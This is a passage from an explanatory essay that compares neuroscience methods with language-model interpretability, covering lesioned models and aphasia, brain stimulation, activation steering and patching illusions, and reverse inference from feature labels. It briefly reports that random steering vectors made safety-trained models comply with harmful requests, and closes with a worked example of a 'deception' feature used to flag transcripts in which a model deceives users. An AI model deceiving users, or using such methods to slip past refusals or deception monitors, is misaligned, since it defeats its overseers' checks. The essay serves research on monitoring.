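But the lesions did not separate the two disorders. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and across all such pairs the overlap was three times what chance would give. The search had optimised the label of a single answer, and when the team tried the Broca and Wernicke lesions on other prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only one of 184 answers. Language still got worse, with the median score on 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition falling from 8.5 to 4 across all the successful lesions. In a dissociation matrix, these lesions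 would look more like rows of uniform damage than a diagonal.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero and repeated this throughout five models with about 1 billion parameters, rather than searching for lesions that match a diagnosis. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for clinical symptoms. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP lesions and in 56.8% after attention lesions. MLP lesions led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the form of words. This difference in symptoms remained when the team compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, which is another way to match for severity.

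The same study compared the models with 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to certain types of aphasia than to others, but the mix and overall frequency of symptoms differed greatly from those of patients. The researchers conclude that human aphasias depend on how people learn and process language, and are not a general result of damage to a language system. Larger models were more robust. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ablating a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

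The models' "phonological" symptoms show that similar errors can have different causes. In a person, such errors can come from trouble assembling the sounds of a word. A text-only model has no sounds to assemble, so if its output is given the same label, the cause must be different.

### Comparing errors on the same pictures

In studies of picture naming, patients and damaged models take the same test. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that some ways of damaging a model reproduced the complete error profiles of individual stroke survivors. The main exception was formal errors, in which someone says a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat". The model made these much less often than patients whose errors were mainly of this kind.

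A matching profile shows only that the patient and the model make each type of error in the same proportion. Both could make 20% semantic errors ("dog" for "cat") but on entirely different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared 88 patients with LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, on each of 175 pictures. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time and collected about 37 million naming attempts.

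They also predicted that LLaVA's formal errors and neologisms (invented words unlike the target) would not occur on the same pictures as the patients', because LLaVA chooses among words with related meanings but does not build words from sounds. As predicted, the correlations for these two types were only 0.11 and 0.08, neither of them significant. The correlations for the other six categories, which include correct answers and failures to respond, were between 0.32 and 0.50.

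Predicting where two systems should differ is a stronger test than looking for resemblance. Even so, correlations of 0.32 to 0.50 account for only about 10% to 25% of the variation between pictures, and shared difficulty could explain part of these correlations. Words like "stethoscope" and "microscope" were hard for both patients and the model, perhaps because they are rare. In the matrix, such pictures are fragile columns, where almost any damage would cause errors. Patients and the model also produced invented words that sound like the target on similar pictures (a correlation of 0.35), although the model has no stage for assembling sounds. Excluding failures to respond, the patients' most common type of error was never the same as the model's.

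In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the same model's errors to the brain. They used patients' test results and brain scans to build regressions that estimate the damage to each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of different error types. They then entered the damaged model's proportions to predict a brain lesion for the model, and compared this with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The two lesions resembled each other more than expected by chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions.

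This calculation uses only the model's proportions of errors, so any two systems with the same proportions will receive the same predicted lesion, however differently they work inside. If the regressions are accurate for patients, even an invented but plausible profile should yield a lesion similar to those of the best-matching patients. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge that such a match does not imply equivalent mechanisms. Evidence of a shared mechanism would have to come from inside the model. For example, researchers could look for one set of components whose loss impairs the choice of meaning but spares the form of the word, and another set with the opposite effect, and then test whether the two sets interact as theories of human naming predict.

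## What stimulation and steering show

Ablation removes a component to show what the system loses. Stimulation and steering add activity to see whether a behaviour appears or grows stronger. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of research on hearing, neuroscientists who find that stimulating a brain region shapes a behaviour take this as evidence that the region plays a causal role in it. To conclude that a component also produces the behaviour in ordinary operation, researchers must assume that the intervention acts on the intended component and little else, and that it puts the component in a state it also reaches without intervention.

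### Shifting a monkey's judgement

One of the best-controlled stimulation experiments targeted the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the monkey's visual cortex. More than 90% of its neurons fire most for motion in a particular direction, and this direction is similar for neighbouring neurons. An experimenter can therefore stimulate a small group of neurons that all fire most for, say, upward motion.

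In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe training monkeys to watch a patch of dots, some moving together and the rest at random. The monkeys reported the shared direction by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a 10-microampere current through an electrode in MT while the dots were visible. They placed the dots in the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons cover, and the shared motion was always in the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one.

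The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys. At 29 of those 30, it made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often. At one site, the current had the same effect as making a further 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and at another site, the equivalent was 20.1%.

Several checks suggest that the current acted locally. In one case, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. When the team moved the dots outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered, the effect shrank greatly or vanished. The current also probably did not trigger eye movements directly, because the positions of the two lights varied across sites and had no consistent relation to the preferred direction.

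Stimulation was only part of the evidence. After damage to MT, monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge direction on the affected side of the visual field, but did as well as before on the other side. Recordings from 60 MT neurons showed that 76% had thresholds within a factor of two of the monkey's. So the neurons carry the information, the animal does worse without them, and extra activity shifts its choices in the direction their tuning predicts. Even so, Newsome and colleagues concluded only that judgements in this task depend partly on MT. They had chosen dots that suit MT neurons, and other kinds of motion perception may rely on other areas.

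The result also depends on the strength of the current. The review *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reports that raising the current to 80 microamperes removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall, probably because it added noise and reached neurons with other preferred directions. An experiment with only the stronger current would have shown that MT matters for the task, but not that its neurons signal direction.

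An effect on one task also does not guarantee an effect on a similar one. MT neurons also respond to depth, and stimulating them biased monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth but not of small ones. Some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the small differences too, so Cicmil and Krug treat this as a case where available information did not contribute to the judgement.

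### Distorting a face

In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) used brain scans and recordings from electrodes over the lower part of a patient's right temporal lobe to study areas of the fusiform gyrus that respond selectively to faces. Stimulating those areas distorted the patient's perception of faces.

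The distorted face supports a weaker conclusion than the monkey experiment does. In MT, the current pushed the animal towards an answer that the researchers could predict from the neurons' tuning. The distortion shows that activity in the area can affect face perception, but noise can also disrupt perception, as the stronger current did in MT. Cicmil and Krug review experiments that are closer to the MT result, in which monkeys judged whether an image showed a face. Stimulating face-selective sites in the temporal lobe made them answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites.

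Later work with patients shows that selectivity does not reliably predict the effect of stimulation. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports distortions at some but not all face-selective sites, and none during sham stimulation, with no current. The paper acknowledges that these were informal bedside reports. In another group of ten patients, only stimulation on the right side of the brain changed how faces looked. Stimulating strongly face-selective sites on the left produced spots of light and other visual changes unrelated to faces.

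Current can spread through tissue, and its effects also travel along the brain's connections. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* measured these distant effects in one patient. Stimulating any of four face-selective regions reduced the selective response to faces in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. If a face looks strange during stimulation, the cause may be disruption in the stimulated region, in a distant region, or in several regions together.

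Stimulation may also fail to reproduce the normal pattern of firing. Patients typically report small spots of light when surgeons stimulate the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, but often report nothing when they stimulate later visual areas. Cicmil and Krug suggest that later areas normally produce more widespread and complex patterns than a single electrode can imitate. Yet monkeys can learn to detect weak currents in every visual area tested, usually after thousands of trials. In one experiment, monkeys that learned to detect these currents in the primary visual cortex became worse at seeing real stimuli in the corresponding part of the visual field. Retraining them on real stimuli restored their vision, but they then needed stronger currents to detect the stimulation. An animal can therefore learn to use an artificial signal that plays no part in its normal vision.

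### What "sufficient" leaves out

Neuroscientists often say that activity in a region is "sufficient" for a behaviour if stimulation produces it, and "necessary" if the behaviour fails without it. In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2017) criticised the field for treating such claims as its gold standard of explanation, and tried to separate what researchers do from what they say and what they mean. Other critics wanted neuroscientists to give up the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, Anderson and Sternberg (2019) defended the phrase, which geneticists have long used.

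Part of the dispute is about the word "sufficient". In logic, a condition is sufficient if the result follows whenever the condition holds, and no stimulation experiment shows this. The current in MT shifted a monkey's choices only when the animal was awake, trained and looking at dots in the right place. The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* gives the example of the lateral septum, a region involved in social behaviour. A slightly different social setting might change the state of another region it projects to, which would change the effect of the same stimulation. Two careful laboratories could then disagree about whether the lateral septum is sufficient.

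*Lost in translation* borrows a more exact term from philosophy, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of factors that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can burn down a house only if there is also oxygen and something flammable. The house could have burned down for other reasons, but in this set of factors the fire would not have started without the short circuit. Most brain regions and network components that respond to stimulation are probably causes of this kind.

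Activity in a region can also be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, where artificial activation can bring back a memory even though several studies found that animals can retrieve memories without this region. Stimulation can therefore reveal a route to retrieval that ablation misses, but it does not show that the animal normally uses that route.

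### How steering works

In a neural network, the equivalent of injecting current is a single addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. The experimenter usually repeats the addition at every new token the model generates.

A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as whether the reply is polite or rude, and subtract the average activation on one set from the average on the other. If the polite replies are also longer, the direction will partly represent length. Researchers can also take a feature's direction from a sparse autoencoder, use the weights of a probe, or use an optimiser to find the direction that changes the output most. Because the optimiser selects a direction only for its effect on the output, that effect is not independent evidence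 that the direction represents anything in the model.

The strength of steering matters as much as the strength of the current from an electrode. Suppose activations along $v$ average 2 on rude text and 6 on polite text, and both vary by about 1 either way. Adding 4 moves a typical rude activation into the polite range. Adding 20 moves it to 22, far beyond anything the later layers received in training, and nobody knows in advance how they will respond.

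A large push also drowns out the rest of the activation, because layer normalisation then scales the whole sum down. If $h$ is perpendicular to $v$, the original content shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert h\rVert^2 + \alpha^2}}.$$

When $\alpha$ is as large as $h$, the original content falls to 71% of its former size, and when $\alpha$ is three times as large, it falls to 32%. A heavily steered model that can write about only one subject may be losing information from its prompt as well as responding to the added direction.

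This matters little to an engineer who only wants to change a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, discusses steering both as a tool for analysing representations and as a practical means of control. Analysis requires more evidence, because the researcher wants to know what the direction does when the model runs without steering.

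### A direction that works without being used

Patching offers a way to choose the strength from natural data. Instead of a fixed $\alpha$, the experimenter measures how far the activation on prompt A lies along $v$ and gives the activation on prompt B the same value:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

This patch keeps the value along $v$ within its normal range. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can still work by putting the network into a state it never enters on its own.

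Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values and combines them into an output $y$:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first hidden value carries the input but doesn't affect the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero. The third passes the input to the output.

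An experimenter now runs the network on 1 and patches in information from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the first value alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching the second alone changes nothing, since it is zero in both runs. But if the experimenter patches along the direction halfway between the first two hidden coordinates' axes, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the output changes. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

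The patch has combined a difference in the useless first value with the dormant second value's influence on the output. The third value, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along $v$.

Plain steering can mislead even more easily, because it does not require the direction to differ between inputs. Adding 2 to the dormant value also changes the output from 1 to 5, although no input activates that value.

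This can easily happen in transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers into the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neurons' activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that the model uses to determine which of the two names came first in the indirect-object sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which seems to contribute little to this task, and to the residual stream just after that layer, which information about the names' order has to pass through.

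The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the task directly | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

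In the MLP, the effect mostly disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. Patching the whole MLP even strengthened the right answer slightly. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. (There, the second row keeps only what the three name mover heads can read when they decide where to attend.)

The team also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction, with a stronger effect. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the information came from the residual stream that entered it. With so many dimensions available, the search could find a direction that turned that information into an effect.

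Makelov and colleagues expect the same thing wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. This may explain why a method for editing facts, called ROME, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact, as other researchers had found. ROME makes a small change to one MLP's weights so that the model gives a new answer, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that over a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits closely resemble a push along one direction, and that this push does almost nothing without the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the fact.

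### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, accept that such directions exist but deny that they are illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights do not transmit, so a faithful representation may well have a disconnected part.

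They illustrate this with the toy network. Everyone agrees that its third hidden value carries the signal, yet the direction for that value, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test the correct direction looks illusory too.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. A patch normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length restores the full output of 5, contrary to the reply's claim that rescaling would make matters worse. Even with rescaling, removing the disconnected part cannot distinguish the misleading direction from the correct one in this toy network. The network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it, and what remains of the misleading direction points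 the same way. Both directions therefore give 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading one gives 2.6, which is more than the correct one gives.

But patching the whole layer distinguishes the toy network from GPT-2's MLP. In the toy network, this patch gives 5, because the signal passes through the hidden layer. In GPT-2, patching the whole MLP did not move the model towards the wrong name. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful signals that cancel each other out, and that a patch along one direction might separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights, and their view seems more plausible.

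Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. The MLP patch made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a reduction of about 50% on the measure in the table, although the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a job, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half of the preference, even if this doesn't reverse the answer. In the tests on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may encode only an instruction to give one particular answer. That is a fair criticism of the tests on facts, but Makelov and colleagues tested the directions for name position on new names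 and sentence templates.

Both teams got nearly the same results in GPT-2 small. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reversed the answer in at least 70% of cases, while patching along one in the MLP reversed it in about 4%. The criticism that still holds is narrower than the word "illusion" suggests. A patch along a learned direction can change behaviour as predicted even if the network does not normally use that direction, so researchers need evidence beyond the change in output.

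Interpretability papers seldom state their assumptions about whether patching activates dormant circuits. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list "patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits" among the assumptions behind causal claims from patching. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for a larger set of 30, but the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so that result is weak evidence about the papers' main text.

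### How reliably steering changes behaviour

Steering is often less effective than its best-known demonstrations suggest. The 2025 study *Steering off Course* tested three ways of intervening on internal computation in up to 36 models. The results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement. Earlier work by Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect also varies from prompt to prompt and that the same vector can push some answers the wrong way, both of which an average effect can hide.

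The 2025 benchmark *AxBench* compared steering with asking for the desired content in the prompt. It used two Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and scored each answer on whether it contained the requested concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. This scoring penalises side effects, since an answer that contains the concept but is otherwise useless gets a low score. Prompting beat every steering method, and sparse autoencoder features did poorly. This does not show that the steered directions are meaningless, because a prompt can engage many parts of the model in a coordinated way, while a steering vector changes one layer by the same amount at every token.

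Random directions can have surprisingly specific effects. *The Rogue Scalpel*, also from 2025, reports that adding random vectors made safety-trained models comply with some harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. If a researcher had found one of these vectors by another method and labelled it "compliance", the experiment would have seemed to confirm the label. A more cautious explanation is that refusal is easy to disrupt, just as some tasks suffer under almost any ablation.

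### Controls for a steering claim

Suppose a researcher claims that a model uses a certain direction to represent politeness. The researcher should first vary the steering strength above and below zero while measuring politeness and the model's general performance. The claim gains support if politeness rises steadily while the activations stay within the range found on ordinary text, and falls when the direction is subtracted. If politeness changes only once the model's other abilities collapse, the experiment resembles the 80-microampere one.

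Adding random directions of the same length at the same layer shows how much of the effect any push of that size would produce. This comparison is fairly easy to beat. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03, so it will rarely affect whatever the model uses for the task. A harder comparison uses differences between average activations on unrelated sets of prompts, scaled to the same length. These differences follow the natural variation of the activations but should have nothing to do with politeness.

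A researcher can use unrelated tasks to test whether the effect is specific, for example by checking that the steered model still does arithmetic, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Related tasks are just as informative. A politeness direction should probably affect letters as well as conversations. It should change the model's judgement of whether someone else's message is polite only if the model uses the same representation for reading and writing. The MT experiments on large and small differences in depth show why a researcher should test for these effects rather than assume them.

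None of these controls would expose the misleading direction in the toy network. Patching along it has a graded effect, larger than that of most random directions, and the network has no other tasks to disrupt. To expose it, the researcher has to compare the steered state with natural ones. Activations should already differ along the direction when polite and rude text passes through the unsteered model, and they should differ in the part of it that later components read. Patching the whole component should have a similar effect. The researcher can also check whether steering changes the later layers in the same way as a naturally polite prompt.

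The residual-stream direction for name position does well on checks of this kind. It separates the two word orders in ordinary runs, and most of it lies in the part of the residual stream that the name mover heads read. Makelov and colleagues also calculated, without patching, which direction most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, and patching along it also made the model prefer the wrong name on average. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small uses something close to that direction to track which name came first, at least in sentences of this type.

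## Inferring content from activity: reverse inference and feature labels

Researchers sometimes conclude that a certain mental process or concept is present solely from observing that a brain region or a network feature is active. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference because researchers in a typical brain-scan experiment do the opposite. They set a task that engages a known process and see which regions respond.

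In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain-scan papers, including his own. Two of his examples concern the striatum, a region deep in the brain that often responds to rewards. In one study, people could punish partners who had let them down in an economic game. The striatum was active when the punishment was effective, and the researchers inferred that punishing is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum of rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

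Reverse inference is deductively invalid. Even if rewards activate the striatum, an active striatum does not prove there was a reward, because something else may have activated it. The conclusion would follow only if nothing but reward activated the striatum. But scientists rarely have deductive proof of anything, so Poldrack asked how much evidence a reverse inference provides.

### Broca's area and language

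Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let $C$ mean that the process is engaged and $A$ that the region is active. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(A \mid C)\,P(C) + P(A \mid \neg C)\,P(\neg C)}.$$

The same rule is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\neg C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}.$$

The first factor on the right, the Bayes factor, measures selectivity, or how much more often the region is active with the process than without it. The second, the prior odds, is how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan. A region that responds to everything has a Bayes factor of 1, so its activity doesn't change the odds.

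Poldrack estimated these quantities for the claim that activity in Broca's area indicates language processing. He searched BrainMap, a database of published brain-scan results, for experimental comparisons that reported activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide in the left frontal lobe.

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
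| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). The ratio of these rates, the Bayes factor, is 2.26, which Poldrack rounds to 2.3. If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the region raises it to 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085) = 0.69, as he reports. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, so activity in the brain's best-known language area is weak evidence of language processing.

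An even prior is also generous, since only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. With a prior of 27%, the probability drops to 45%, because 199 of the 365 comparisons in the table in which the region was active did not concern language. With a prior of 10%, it drops to 20%. Poldrack points out that researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate, and that the prior is relatively low in those cases.

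Inactivity is even less informative. Because the region was inactive in four out of five language comparisons, finding it inactive lowers a 50% prior only to 47%.

The size of the region also affects the strength of the inference. When Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres, the Bayes factor rose to 4.5, and when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres, it fell to 1.7. Researchers often equate Broca's area with a fold of the frontal lobe that has the volume of a cube about 27 millimetres wide, so their inferences are probably weaker than the one in the table.

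These figures are rough because they are based on counts of published results, and Poldrack did not settle how much the choice of studies in the database biases them. The category "language" also combines spelling, speech sounds, meaning, speech and syntax, whereas researchers usually want to infer something more specific. He thought strong reverse inferences would not be possible until researchers had a much more detailed list of mental processes.

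### Restricting the question

Some reviewers began to use the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, says he would never use in a review. He was replying to Florian Hutzler, who had calculated the strength of reverse inferences within a single task. Poldrack's original formula already made the prior depend on the task, and Hutzler also estimated the region's selectivity within the task. This can help a great deal, because many things that activate a region do not occur in a given task. For example, if a region responds to spelling, pain and music, and participants are reading without pain or music, activity there suggests spelling.

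Poldrack accepted Hutzler's analysis and objected only to its scope. He wrote that in practice researchers almost always use reverse inference when they do not know what to expect, and seldom have earlier data from very similar tasks. This seems right, but it is an objection to how researchers use the inference. Someone who has data from the same task can make a much stronger case.

Edouard Machery proposed in 2014 that researchers should use activity to compare two specific hypotheses, without estimating the probability of either. The relevant quantity is then

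$$\frac{P(A \mid C_1)}{P(A \mid C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two processes that might explain the behaviour. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve fear, 60% of those that involve surprise and 20% of those that involve boredom. Its activity favours fear over boredom by three to one, whatever the priors, but does not distinguish fear from surprise. The comparison is sound, and it suits experiments designed to decide between two theories. It cannot tell anyone that fear was present, because both hypotheses may be wrong.

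A dispute about pain shows what can happen when researchers draw a stronger claim from a comparison. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger argued that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. They used Neurosynth, a database that automatically collects reported activations and frequent terms from thousands of papers. Calzavarini and Cevolani recount in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected to this use of it.

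Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked terms by their z-scores. A z-score measures how confident one can be that an association exists. It tends to rise with the number of studies, so even a weak association can have a high z-score. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that they were not making a claim about effect sizes. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni answered that reverse inference depends on conditional probabilities, and that their definition of selectivity could not support their conclusion.

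The priors were also a problem. Pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies in the database and memory in 16%, but Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 50% so that users can compare common terms with rare ones. If activity in some region has a Bayes factor of 3 for both terms, each has a probability of 75% under the default prior. With the actual frequencies as priors, the probability is 10% for pain and 36% for memory. Those frequencies are also not the right priors for a particular person in a scanner, since they reflect what neuroscientists choose to study. Yarkoni concluded that researchers can infer almost nothing from activity in the region about whether someone is in pain.

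Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic, because researchers have hardly begun to discuss how to compare rival explanations of the same activity. They also distinguish between using reverse inference to justify a conclusion and using it to find hypotheses worth testing. In an example of the second use, one team searched Neurosynth for functions associated with parts of the striatum and found a link between one part and working memory. Earlier researchers had probably missed the link because studies of working memory tend to report activity in the cortex. This kind of search can be useful even when the Bayes factor is weak, as long as someone then tests the hypothesis in an experiment.

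### Decoding from the whole brain

Other researchers have trained classifiers on patterns of activity across the whole brain instead of judging informally from a single region. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, describe a classifier that identified which of eight tasks a person was doing with more than 80% accuracy, after training on other people's scans. A later one distinguished 26 experimental comparisons with more than 50% accuracy, compared with about 4% for guessing if all were equally common. When it made mistakes, it often confused similar tasks from different studies, which suggests that it had learned something general about the tasks.

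Unlike informal reverse inference, decoding lets researchers measure the error rate on people the classifier has never seen. But as Poldrack and Yarkoni point out, high accuracy is much easier to achieve when there are few candidates. A classifier trained on eight tasks must choose one of them even if the person in the scanner is doing a ninth. Its accuracy therefore applies only when those eight tasks are the only possibilities. Weiskopf argues that decoding does not in itself answer the old worries about reverse inference, and that it encourages a shift from explanation to prediction.

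### How a feature gets its label

A researcher makes the same inference when reading an active feature in a language model as standing for "deception". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on false discoveries, counts reverse inference among the problems that neuroscientists faced before interpretability researchers did. Unlike a brain region, which has an anatomical name, a feature from a sparse autoencoder comes with only a number, so its label is already an interpretation.

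To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large body of text and record how active the feature is at every token. They select the passages with the highest activation, perhaps 20, and a person or another language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model usually does this because a dictionary may contain millions of features.

A reverse inference requires knowing how often the feature fires when the concept is present and how often it fires when the concept is absent. The top passages don't provide either rate, because they show only what the text is like when the feature is most active.

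A hypothetical feature fires on 100,000 of 10 million passages. The 20 passages that activate it most strongly all involve someone telling a lie, so the labeller writes "deception". But only 30% of the passages on which it fires involve lying. The rest are about surprise parties, poker and stage magic, and they activate the feature less strongly. The 10 million passages include 500,000 that involve lying, and the feature fires on only 30,000 of them. So the label fits all of the top 20 examples, but it is wrong for 70% of the passages on which the feature fires, and the feature misses 94% of the passages that involve lying. A longer list of top examples would not reveal the misses, because it would include only passages on which the feature fires.

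Labellers can find the false alarms with little effort by reading further down the list and sampling passages from every level of activation. To find the misses, they have to start from the concept, collecting passages that involve lying and checking whether the feature fires.

A neuron's apparent meaning also depends on the text used to study it. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one theme in one dataset and an unrelated theme in another. Neuroscientists have met a similar problem with the anterior insula, a region folded beneath the surface of the brain. Poldrack and Yarkoni list studies that link it to pain, awareness of the body, error monitoring, sustained attention and the processing of speech sounds. Someone who had read only the pain studies would have labelled it a pain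 region. A wider comparison found that nearly all kinds of task activate it, and that its strongest associations are with switching between tasks and holding back responses.

### Testing the label

Researchers often test a label by giving it to a second language model, which then predicts how active the feature will be on new passages. In a simpler version, the second model sees a mixture of passages and picks out those on which the feature should fire. Either test can expose a bad label, but the score depends on which passages go into the mixture.

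If the passages without the concept are a random sample, most will be recipes, sports reports and computer code, and almost any label related to lying will separate them from the passages with the concept. Near misses make a harder test. For "deception", they might include honest negotiations, sentences such as "She told him the truth" and essays about the ethics of lying. A feature that also fires on these may stand for honesty as a topic, or for conflict between people.

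The proportion of deceptive passages in a test matters even when the passages are well chosen. If a feature fires on 90% of deceptive passages and 1% of others, and half the test passages are deceptive, then 99% of the passages it fires on will be deceptive. That figure does not show how reliable the feature will be where deception is rare.

Labels can also be ambiguous in a way that matters for safety. A feature labelled "deception" may fire when a model reads about a liar, writes a story about one, considers whether a user is lying, or misleads the user itself. All four cases could fit the same label, just as all kinds of language task fitted one category in BrainMap. To support a claim about the model's own conduct, researchers need transcripts in which the model did or did not deceive someone. They usually obtain these by telling a model to lie, but a feature that detects lies told on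 instruction may not detect lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

Steering with a feature is another way to check its label, but it shows how the direction can change the output, not when the feature is normally active.

### A deception feature and its base rate

Suppose researchers have done all this and found a very good feature. It fires on 90% of transcripts in which the model deceives the user and on only 1% of ordinary ones. Deception occurs in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. Out of a million transcripts, one would expect these numbers:

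| | Deceptive | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Feature silent | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the feature fires, the probability of deception is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. The feature's Bayes factor is 90, about 40 times that of Broca's area for language and far above the threshold for strong evidence. But 11 out of 12 alarms are false, because ordinary transcripts are much more common than deceptive ones. To raise the probability to 50%, the researchers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. To reach 90%, they would have to reduce it to about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000.

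An 8% probability can still be useful. A developer that reviews only the flagged transcripts reads about 1% of the total and finds 90% of the deceptive ones. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the flag alone that the model was being deceptive in any single transcript.

If the feature is inactive, the probability of deception falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. This is some reassurance, but nearly all of the reduction depends on the 90% detection rate. If the feature detected only 6% of cases, as the invented feature above does, the probability would barely change.

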